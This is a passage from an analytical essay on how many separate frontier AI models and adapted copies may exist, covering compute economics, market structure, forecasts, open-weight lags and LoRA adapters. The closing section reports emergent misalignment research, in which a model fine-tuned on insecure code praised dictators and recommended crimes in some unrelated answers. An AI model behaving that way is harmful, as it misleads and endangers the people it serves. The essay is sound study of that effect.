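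The break-even condition from the previous section also favours more models. If each task takes 100 times as many tokens, a separate model can recover its training cost over far more tokens, and a specialised model that reaches the answer with less reasoning could save a great deal of compute. Ord's scenario could therefore have fewer copies and more models.

The economics would be different if developers used the extra compute during training. They could have a model reason at length about many problems, train a new model to reach the same answers more directly, and then repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. In each round, it used a long search to find better moves than its neural network could find alone, then trained the network to predict those moves. Ord is unsure whether language models can keep improving this way for long. If they can, the extra cost is again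 a one-off, which favours a few expensive models with many cheap copies.

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026), a reply to a related essay by Ord, argues that the burden of running costs may not last. Its main evidence is how fast the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has fallen. To answer about 27 percent of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Its price per token was higher, so the total cost fell less than the number of tokens did, by a factor of about three in eight months.

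More broadly, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given task falls very roughly five to ten times per year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. A later Epoch AI report, from September 2026, found that costs on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, falling costs would take less than two years to offset a 100-fold increase in compute per task. Hardware also helps. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew only 2.6 times.

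Epoch AI notes that small models distilled from larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so costs for real work may be falling more slowly than these rates imply. It also expects that models below some minimum size can't be good general agents.

If Epoch AI is right, running copies becomes cheap again within a few years of each new ability appearing. The effect on the number of models is less clear. The savings often come from replacing one model with another, and a replacement distilled from a frontier model counts as a new model but isn't very independent of the old one. Fast progress also leaves less time for a separate model to pay for itself. If next year's general model will do the same work for a tenth of the price, the owner of a specialised model has to recover its cost within the year. This gives a hospital or a bank a good reason to keep licensing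 models instead of building its own.

### What it costs to split the compute

So far this section has taken the size of the training run as given and considered how many copies of the model the same compute could run. A developer can also choose how much to train, and this choice gives the strongest reason, from compute alone, for having one model.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, writing for Epoch AI, worked out how an AI system's output depends on T, the compute spent on training it, and I, the compute spent on running it. They made two assumptions. With a given model, twice as much running compute produces twice as much output, because it runs twice as many copies. And a developer can divide the training compute by some factor x and still get the same output, provided that it multiplies the running compute by x raised to a power c:

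f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × xᶜ)

A developer could use less compute for training and more for running by having a weaker model make several attempts at each problem. It could do the reverse by training a smaller model on much more data. If the developer cuts training compute tenfold, it needs ten times the running compute to make up for it if c is 1, but only about three times as much if c is 0.5.

The second assumption holds for any x, so we can choose x = T. That gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × Tᶜ). By the first assumption, output is proportional to the running compute when training is fixed, and here training is fixed at 1. Therefore

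output ∝ I × Tᶜ

Erdil and Besiroglu take c to be around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Ord cites earlier Epoch AI work in which using ten times more compute on a task helped as much as 3 to 10 times more training, which would put c between 1 and about 2.

With c = 1, doubling both kinds of compute gives four times the output, since there are twice as many copies and each does twice as much with its share of the compute. Under this function, a developer with a fixed total of compute gets the most output by using c / (1 + c) of it for training, which is half when c = 1 and a third when c = 0.5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 44 percent of its compute in 2025 to run models and the rest for training and experiments.

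Erdil and Besiroglu consider only one model, and the extension to several that follows is not theirs. Suppose that a planner divides both kinds of compute evenly among m models and trains each one from scratch. Each model has T/m for training and I/m for running, so their combined output is proportional to

m × (I/m) × (T/m)ᶜ = I × Tᶜ / mᶜ

Splitting compute among m models reduces output by a factor of mᶜ. With ten models, output falls to a tenth if c = 1 and to about a third if c = 0.5. If c were as high as 2, it would fall to a hundredth. The whole loss comes from giving each model only a tenth of the training compute. Dividing the running compute doesn't reduce output, because ten groups of copies can together do as much as one big group.

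Splitting compute unevenly among models reduces total output less than splitting it evenly. If each model's share of training compute equals its share of running compute, and c = 1, total output is divided by the effective number of models defined earlier. Four models with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the compute have an effective number of 3.3, and together they produce 30 percent of what one model would.

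Specialisation would have to bring large gains to offset these penalties. With the even split among ten models, each model would have to do ten times as much in its own field, per unit of running compute, as a general model with the same amount of training. With c = 0.5, it would have to do about 3.2 times as much. Whatever the value of c, sticking to one field would have to make training ten times as effective.

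That may be possible where fields have almost nothing in common. A commenter on devrandom's post gave the example of a model trained on 20 terabytes of genetic sequences, which should predict DNA better than an equally large model that also had to learn 14 terabytes of computer code. But a tax lawyer and a hospital administrator both need to read, write, plan and notice contradictions. Separate models for ten such professions would each have to learn these skills.

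Developers can avoid most of the penalty by sharing a base model. Suppose the planner uses 90 percent of the training compute on a common base and divides the other 10 percent equally among ten fine-tuned versions. Each version then gets 91 percent of the original training compute. If fine-tuning compute is as effective as the rest, each version has to be only about 10 percent better in its field to make up for the split when c = 1. The function therefore supports having few base models but gives little reason to have few sets of weights.

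### Where extra training stops helping

The penalty depends on the assumption that more training always makes a model more productive, but Erdil and Besiroglu expect that for any particular task, training beyond some amount will not improve the model in any way that matters. A system that copies figures from invoices into a spreadsheet may reach that point with much less training than one that looks for new drugs.

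Splitting training compute among several models doesn't reduce their total output as long as each model still gets the threshold amount. If the planner has ten times the threshold amount, ten models can each have enough, and together they produce as much as one model would. If the planner has only four times the threshold amount, each of the ten gets 40 percent of what it needs, and when c = 1 they together produce 40 percent as much as one model would.

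A sensible planner wouldn't train a single model far past the threshold, and would use the spare compute to run more copies. This makes the comparison slightly less favourable to ten models. If training one model to the threshold takes 1 percent of the total compute, training ten takes 10 percent. That leaves 90 percent for running them instead of 99, so output falls by about 9 percent. This loss could be worth accepting if ten models are less likely to fail together.

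Training separate models should therefore take the least compute for work that AI already does about as well as anyone needs, and much more at the frontier, where further training still helps a lot.

The formula may also overstate how well a very large number of models would perform. Erdil and Besiroglu say that trading compute between training and running typically works over only a few orders of magnitude. Ten models with a tenth of the training compute each are probably within that range. A thousand models might be so poorly trained that they couldn't do the hardest work however long they ran.

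The assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much work is also doubtful. In a July 2026 report, Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results may limit progress from millions of automated researchers. If each extra copy of a model adds less than the one before, giving some of the compute to a different model sacrifices less, so long as that model can do something the copies can't.

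### Firms instead of a planner

No planner decides how the world's AI compute is divided. If c = 1 and two equal firms each train their own model, their combined output is half what it would be if they pooled their compute. In principle, one firm could license the other's model and the two could share the gain, but they might not agree on a price, or neither might want to depend on a competitor.

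Firms also train models for reasons that a planner wouldn't count. A new firm can make money by taking customers from an existing one, even if its service is much the same, so competition can produce more models than would maximise output. Total compute isn't fixed either, because a rival's investors may pay for chips that nobody would otherwise have bought. On the other hand, if a separate model makes it less likely that everyone's systems fail at once, most of the benefit goes to people who never paid for it, so firms have too little reason to provide that sort of variety.

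Competition for chips tends to favour the best-trained model. With c = 1, a firm whose model has had twice the training gets twice the output from each hour of chip time, so it can pay more for that hour. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* expected the first company with AI that could replace skilled workers to outbid everyone else for cloud computing and use the profits to rent still more. If two companies had such AI, they would bid against each other, and the chips would run one model or the other. A smaller developer can keep running its own model if it already owns its chips, if a government funds it, or if its customers' work no longer benefits from more training.

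## How many developers can afford a separate frontier model

A smaller developer can run its own model only if someone has already paid to make it. According to premise 2, almost no one can afford to make a rival model. Published figures for the cost differ by a factor of a thousand or more, largely because some cover a single training run and others a company's whole computing budget.

### The final run and the rest of the bill

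Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 4 × 10¹⁴ if training uses 40 percent of its capacity, so a final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, cites a small run that cost $73 for three hours on eight H100s, or about $3 per chip-hour. At that price, the 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $210 million. The cluster of 24,000 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3 could finish it in four months.

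Many companies and most rich governments could pay that. Smaller runs cost far less. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gives a cost of about $5.6 million for the final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments.

Much larger figures often refer to the price of a whole cluster. In Epoch AI's median forecast, the hardware for the largest training run of 2030 costs $200 billion. If the chips last four years, a four-month run uses a twelfth of their life, so its share of the hardware cost is about $17 billion. The owner can use the rest of the time for experiments, other models or serving customers. A newcomer with no customers would have to rent the chips or find some other use for them.

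Experiments and failed runs add to the cost of a frontier model. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress to better algorithms, and developing those takes compute for experiments, among other things. Developers also pay human experts to write training data. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on this data, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Developers must also pay the salaries of the few people who know how to do this work.

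Outsiders rarely learn how a company divides its compute between final training runs and everything else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists this allocation among three things the public should be able to track. If final runs took a tenth of all development compute, for example, a $210 million run would imply a computing bill of $2.1 billion, not counting data and salaries.

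Anthropic's finances suggest that the cost of the final training run may matter little by itself. *Anthropic’s S-1 compute plans are ‘highly uncertain’, analyst says* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's draft filing to go public shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.1 billion. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost little more than 1 percent of that revenue. Yet Anthropic could spend $750 billion on compute. That sum indicates what a rival would have to keep up with, although it isn't the price of a model, because it has to cover serving customers as well as research.

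A follower that copies a proven method can skip many of the experiments behind it, provided it finds out what the method was.

### Fixed costs in a growing market

Because copies of a trained model are so cheap, two developers who share a market pay twice for training that one could have paid for once. A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than several can. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, argue that the market for large AI models could be a natural monopoly, because pretraining has a high fixed cost and developers need scarce compute, specialists and data of their own.

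Price competition can also keep the number of firms low. If two models are equally good, their owners have reason to undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of running them. Neither owner then recovers the cost of training, so a third firm has little reason to enter. According to an online summary of the study, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, the study's evidence includes pricing of roughly this kind. The study also found that a new entrant had reached the top within 17 months, so high costs had not closed the market by 2024.

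One might expect a growing market to solve the problem by making room for more firms. In a standard model of competition, each of n equal firms gets one nth of customers' total spending, S, and its profit margin is also one nth of the price. It therefore earns S/n² before development costs. Firms keep entering until this only just covers the development cost, F:

S/n² = F, so n = √(S/F)

If customers spend $100 billion over the life of one generation of models, and each model costs $4 billion to develop, the market can support five developers. If customers spend $400 billion, it can support ten.

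This works only if F stays at $4 billion. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why it often doesn't. When a firm can attract customers by spending more on quality, a bigger market makes quality more valuable, so the firms already there raise their spending. The cost of entry then grows along with the market. Suppose that 1 percent more quality costs β percent more to develop. In a simple version of Sutton's model, the number of firms settles where

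n + 1/n − 2 = β/2

The equation no longer includes market size. Each firm still spends S/n², so when n is 2, each spends $25 billion in the $100 billion market and $100 billion in the $400 billion market.

The formula from the previous section gives a rough value for β. There, the work done in an hour of chip time was proportional to Tᶜ, where T is training compute. Doing 1 percent more work per hour therefore takes about 1/c percent more training, which makes β equal to 1/c. If c is 1, there is room for exactly two firms. If c is 0.5, n comes to 2.6, so there is still room only for two. For six firms to survive, c would have to be around 0.1, which would mean that extra training hardly improved the product. (Sutton wasn't writing about AI, and this is only an illustration. It treats a model that does twice as much work per hour as twice as good, and ignores every other difference between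 models.)

Spending has risen with the market. Epoch AI found that investment in the largest training run had been growing about threefold a year, and that revenue had recently grown at a similar pace. Anthropic's plans fit this pattern.

Real markets also leave room for more developers than the equation does, because customers may prefer different models for different work. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their general ability predicted, while several did worse on a test with images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Firms whose products differ in this way don't have to compete only on price.

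Some developers can also survive without recovering their costs from model sales. Google and Meta make money from other businesses, and a government that wants its own model may fund it as it funds an army, without expecting a profit. Even a commercial developer can operate at a loss as long as investors expect it to succeed. So the sunk-cost argument explains why a richer AI market could still have few profitable leaders, but it doesn't limit the number of models.

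### Epoch AI's forecast

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast how many models to expect. The forecast excludes post-trained versions and counts only "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive, historically significant or the best at something.

To make the forecast, Epoch AI first projected the compute of each year's largest training run from hardware investment, computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. It assumed that the training compute of other models would be spread below that maximum much as it was from 2010 to 2024, with an adjustment for how many developers stay close to the top. It then drew one random sample from this distribution for each notable model it expected that year and counted how many exceeded a given amount of compute.

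The median scenario assumes past trends continue, including that the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6 times a year. Epoch AI also worked out a conservative scenario, in which AI progress disappoints investors, and an aggressive one, in which many developers make a lot of money from AI.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
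| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |

In the median scenario, 235 models exceed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold by 2030, but only 11 new models that year are near the frontier. The counts differ because the threshold is fixed while the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6 times a year, or about 2,000 times over five years. A model that just passes the threshold in 2030 will have used about 1/2,000 as much training compute as the largest, so most of the 235 will be far behind.

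Eleven models could come from only five or six companies if each trains two large base models a year. Epoch AI calls the historical trend behind the figure of eleven weak, and the conservative scenario instead uses the historical median, which is three.

The totals are much larger at lower thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's count also leaves out many smaller models. When it made the forecast, at least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 met its notability standard.

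### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a reason to doubt the compute estimates behind such counts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms.

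In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous author backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic hasn't reached it just by moving compute to a later stage of training. But "most" still allows for exceptions. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, and guessed that Fable 5.0 may have used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

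Leading developers usually keep their training compute secret, so it is hard to say whether 30 models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by then. If a company at the frontier was mostly staying below that threshold, a count based on outside estimates could easily be too high. But McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so those competitors may have needed more compute for models that were no better.

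10²⁶ FLOP has become a poor test of whether a developer is at the frontier. Epoch AI points out that when the EU's AI Act was drafted, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a better model. Developers now also depend on distillation, AI-written data and long post-training, which compute-based rules often don't count. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the one it supported before.

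### How cheaper training could let more developers in

Anthropic's disclosure can seem to undermine premise 2. If some of the best models cost less than a couple of hundred million dollars to train, many organisations could afford one. Ho and colleagues also estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, abilities that took a $210 million training run this year would take a $35 million run next year and a $6 million one the year after, even if chips didn't get cheaper.

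Followers can also train on the outputs of models that already have the abilities they want, so estimates of how fast their costs fall are higher, at a factor of 16 to 60 per year for 2023 to 2025. These estimates vary widely with the choice of models and benchmarks, and some of the apparent savings come from developers training their models to do well on the benchmarks.

Newcomers can get many of these improvements for free. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, someone using only public material in 2025 could get the same result with about 1/44 of the compute needed in 2019. However, their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of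 the size discussed here, and small models may benefit from different improvements than large ones.

There is also enough hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. It expects their share to grow, perhaps by a lot, within a few years.

Open-weight models are the best evidence that followers catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

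These lags have no obvious trend. When their weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. K3.1 Pro's lag then grew to 93 days because another month passed without a better open-weight release. Closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released, which would make the real lag longer.

Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on Kimi K3 using the same base model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the two versions differ mainly in their post-training, which included much more reinforcement learning for K3.1 Pro. They count as one model under Epoch AI's counting rule. A developer that has paid for one good base model can therefore stay close to the leaders for a while without paying for another.

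The lag is longer in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity in October 2026 and scored about where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Developers may choose to accept part of such a gap. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (programs that break into other software) before releasing the model's weights.

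### How secret methods could keep them out

The same disclosure also supports the opposite conclusion. Dozens of companies could afford a $210 million final training run, yet they don't have models as good as Claude. Something else must be holding them back, probably methods, data, experienced staff and the compute to run experiments.

The companies behave as if their methods were valuable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. McCandlish also acknowledged that revealing Anthropic's training compute would harm the company competitively. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure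 of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said much the same about the training data that OpenAI published in November.

Pachocki's figures were for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since 2022, measured on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This could mean OpenAI had found much better methods that outsiders didn't know about.

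*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a less dramatic possible explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once, and it had plenty of unused compute. The jump would then be partly a return to the earlier trend, and weaker evidence of secret breakthroughs. The dates fit, but gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened.

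A lag of a few months now covers more progress than it used to. At the pace since February 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss falls as much in three months as it previously did in 21. A developer that stays three months behind could therefore be falling further behind in ability. Raschka's lag in days can't show this, but the underlying index scores can.

Small developers might also have trouble finding the best methods for themselves, because some improvements help a lot in large training runs and hardly at all in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who could afford only the small test would probably drop the idea. Testing improvements of this kind is expensive, which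 weakens the earlier suggestion that a rival could move far from the standard recipe in small, cheap steps.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the essay cited above for its chip prices, estimates a much smaller gain from algorithms. It estimates that better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, apart from the Transformer (the basic design of today's language models) and a correction to how developers balance model size against data. Its main example is OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. By 2026, a model of equal ability cost $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. This breakdown is a guess that fits the total, and the essay's author admits to having no experience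 training language models.

If data matters that much, newcomers may have few secret algorithms to discover, but getting the data is still a barrier. Some of the best data is proprietary work by paid experts, and some comes from larger models. A developer who depends on data from larger models can make a cheap model only after someone else has paid to train a larger one.

A rough calculation helps compare a shortage of compute with ignorance of the latest methods. Suppose the leader's training compute grows 4.6 times a year, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, and that methods improve sixfold a year. Effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, then grows about 28-fold a year. A follower with equally good methods but only a tenth of the compute is behind by

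log 10 / log 28 ≈ 0.69 years

or about eight months. If its methods are also six months out of date, they are less efficient by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, and the total lag is nearly a year. So on these numbers a tenfold shortage of compute hurts more than six months of secrecy. However, if the leader's compute stayed the same and only its methods improved, the six months of secrecy would cost the follower the full six months.

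By the same calculation, Moonshot's 93-day lag corresponds to a gap of only about 2.3 times in effective compute. If Moonshot had much less hardware than the leaders, its methods must have been very good, or it made up some of the difference by learning from their models' outputs. Either way, the leaders' secrecy had not kept it far behind.

Cheaper training makes it easier to match what the leading developers could do six months or a year ago. It helps much less with overtaking them, because they use the same savings to improve their next model, along with any methods they haven't published.

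### Few at the front and many behind

Few developers are at the very front. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, level with Claude Fable 5.1. The sunk-cost equation also gives two leading companies when c is 1, although one month's ranking is weak evidence for it.

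The ranking also depends on the test. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that another index, from Artificial Analysis, gave Opus 5.5 a score of 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro 55, and GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 53 each. Moonshot, in second place, charged half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5, which suggests that customers would still pay extra for the best model or for a company they knew.

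The group is larger if it includes developers up to about seven months behind. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Amazon all qualify on general ability, and Z.ai does on cybersecurity, which makes at least six organisations with separate models. A year earlier, Ho and colleagues had found that the leading models were similarly close together. The top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier rose 0.55 units a year, or a little over four months of progress. Their developers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

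Many more models exist behind the frontier, and developers add to them every year. Published open-weight models remain available as the frontier advances. The number of developers at the frontier could stay at two or three through 2030 while the number of base models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP rises into the hundreds. Forecasts of few models and forecasts of many could then both be correct, depending on which models are counted.

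Models that trail the leaders by a few months also get a lot of use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. They report that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers was handling at the end of March. Token counts don't show how valuable the work was, and Fireworks' total covers many models. Still, trailing models do so much work that an effective number calculated only from the two or three leading developers would be too low.

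## Whether specialised copies become different systems

Even if all the world's AI work ran on a dozen base models, people would adapt those models to thousands of jobs. Whether the adapted copies still behave like one system depends on what the adaptation changes. The three common ways to adapt a model differ a lot in cost and in how deeply they change it.

### Context, adapters and full fine-tuning

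The simplest way to specialise an instance is to give it its own context, such as a law firm's house rules and old contracts. Deleting this text undoes the change, but processing it takes compute. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to read a handbook of 50,000 tokens, which takes an H100 chip about 18 seconds at 40 percent of its capacity. The server then has to keep the results in memory while the instance uses them. Context works well for facts and instructions, but less well for a skill that takes thousands of examples to learn, since the examples may not fit.

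Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Suppose a developer has 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. By the 6ND rule, one pass through them with the same model takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a little under an hour of one H100's time. The developer would spread the work over several chips, because training needs much more memory than running the model. Training the base model took about five million times as much compute. The developer then spends more on chips to hold the fine-tuned model, which is another 140-gigabyte file, than on the fine-tuning itself.

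An adapter is a compromise between the two. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, called matrices, that turn one list of numbers into another. A matrix W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million weights. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices beside it: A, with 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B, with 8,192 rows and 16 columns. For an input x, the adapted model computes

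output = Wx + BAx

The number 16 is the adapter's rank. A and B together hold 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many as W. A reduces the 8,192 inputs to 16 numbers before B expands them again. The adapter can therefore respond to only 16 patterns in the input and change the output in only 16 directions, a limit that full fine-tuning does not have.

Training an adapter also takes less computation, about 4N per token instead of 6N, because it doesn't require calculating how to change W.

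Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined 7,051 public LoRA adapters for seven base models and found a median rank of 16. For a base model with 8 billion parameters, the median adapter takes up about 84 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with 16 gigabytes for the base model. A company with ten million users could give each of them a personal adapter of that size and store them all in 840 terabytes, while ten million full copies of the model would take 160,000 terabytes.

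### Why a shared base is cheap to serve

Sharing the work of reading the weights from memory for each token saves more than sharing storage does. Suppose that the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the hardware can read 24 terabytes per second. Reading the weights once takes about 4 milliseconds, and with one user this produces one token. With a hundred users, the hardware can apply each weight to all hundred requests each time it reads it, producing a hundred tokens in the same 4 milliseconds.

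This stops working when the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. At two bytes per weight, the model has 50 billion weights and needs 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Hardware that can do 7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second reaches that point at about 290 users. Long contexts lower the limit because users don't share them. If each user's stored context is one gigabyte, a hundred users add another 100 gigabytes to read at every step, which doubles the time per step.

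If each of the hundred users had a separate, fully fine-tuned model, the hardware would have to hold 10 terabytes of weights and read them all to give everyone one token, which would take about 417 milliseconds. If each user instead had a 0.4-gigabyte adapter, the hardware would read the shared base model once and then 40 gigabytes of adapters, which would take about 5.8 milliseconds. Each token would therefore take 40 percent longer with adapters than with a single shared model, and a hundred times as long with separate models.

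*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that works this way. It keeps every adapter in the computer's ordinary memory and copies only those required for current requests to the chip. It runs all the requests through the base model together and computes each adapter's small contribution separately. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on one A100 chip, the system handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. The researchers also tested a setup that merged each adapter into its own full copy of the model. It handled 2.04 requests per second with five adapters and ran out of memory with 100.

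The loss was so small partly because only some of the 2,000 adapters were in use at any moment. *LoRazor* (2026) measured vLLM, a widely used serving program, and found that its throughput fell as the number of different adapters in use at once increased. With 128 adapters, the LoRazor method handled two and a half to three times as many requests as vLLM, in part by switching adapters off before a request was finished. Customers would get faster answers that were slightly less specialised.

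Adapters also make it harder for teams of agents to share computation. If ten instances with the same weights all begin by reading the same long report, the server can process it once and reuse the result. Kliukovkin explains that results computed under one adapter are generally not valid under another, so ten agents with different adapters would normally each have to process the report. The owner of such a team therefore has a reason to specialise the agents through instructions alone.

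Businesses use adapters on a large scale. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes commercial services with hundreds of adapters on one base. Kliukovkin, citing the same work, reports that one model in one region had more than a thousand adapters, and that the five most popular received over 70 percent of requests. Even if those five were equally popular, the squares of their shares would sum to at least 0.098, so the effective number of adapters was at most about ten.

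### Family trees

The bases themselves are concentrated too, at least among open-weight models. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), the share of new fine-tunes and adapters built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent by February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent and fell to 11. Counted by the organisation behind the base, those shares give an effective number of about two, however the remaining 20 percent was divided. (Qwen has released many base models, so the number of bases is higher.)

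Most of these derivatives are on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on all 1.86 million models there and used the stated links between them to draw family trees. One tree starts from an IBM Granite model and has 146 descendants over five generations. Only five of the base model's 18 children are fine-tunes. The others are quantised versions, which store the same weights with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

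Laufer and colleagues also found that models from one family resembled each other more than models picked at random. Surprisingly, two fine-tunes of the same parent were on average more alike than a fine-tune and its parent. Developers tended to change their models in the same directions, for example by narrowing a multilingual model to English.

This seems to suggest that specialising makes copies differ from the base model but not very much from each other. But the comparison used the models' documentation and descriptive data, such as licences, languages and tasks, and two models can have nearly identical descriptions because their developers used the same template. So although the family trees are good evidence of where models come from, they are weak evidence of how the models behave.

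### Does specialising change a model's values?

The two sides of the earlier debate about likeness disagreed on this point. A defender of the argument from compute costs held that, once a system is general enough, specialising it only means specifying a task. If the system can already draft contracts, diagnose illnesses and write software, a prompt or some light fine-tuning is enough to specify the job its user wants. On this view, the system either is really trying to do the tasks people give it or picked up some other aim during training, and assigning it tax law instead of software wouldn't change which.

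The defender agreed that fine-tuning a base model into a capable general system could shape its values, but said that all the specialised copies would share that fine-tuning.

The critic expected fine-tuning for each task to matter much more, and asked whether the claim about locating tasks applied to GPT-3, which developers were already fine-tuning differently for different tasks. The defender replied that the claim was meant for systems that pursue a goal fairly coherently, and that they were quite unsure about it even for those systems.

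Whether specialised copies become different systems depends mainly on whether a model has one fairly stable aim underneath its behaviour or a range of possible characters that later training can select from. If it has one stable aim, training it on a narrow job should leave its answers to unrelated questions mostly unchanged.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. A second model scored the answers and rated about 20 percent as misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6 percent on a broader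 set of 48 questions chosen in advance.

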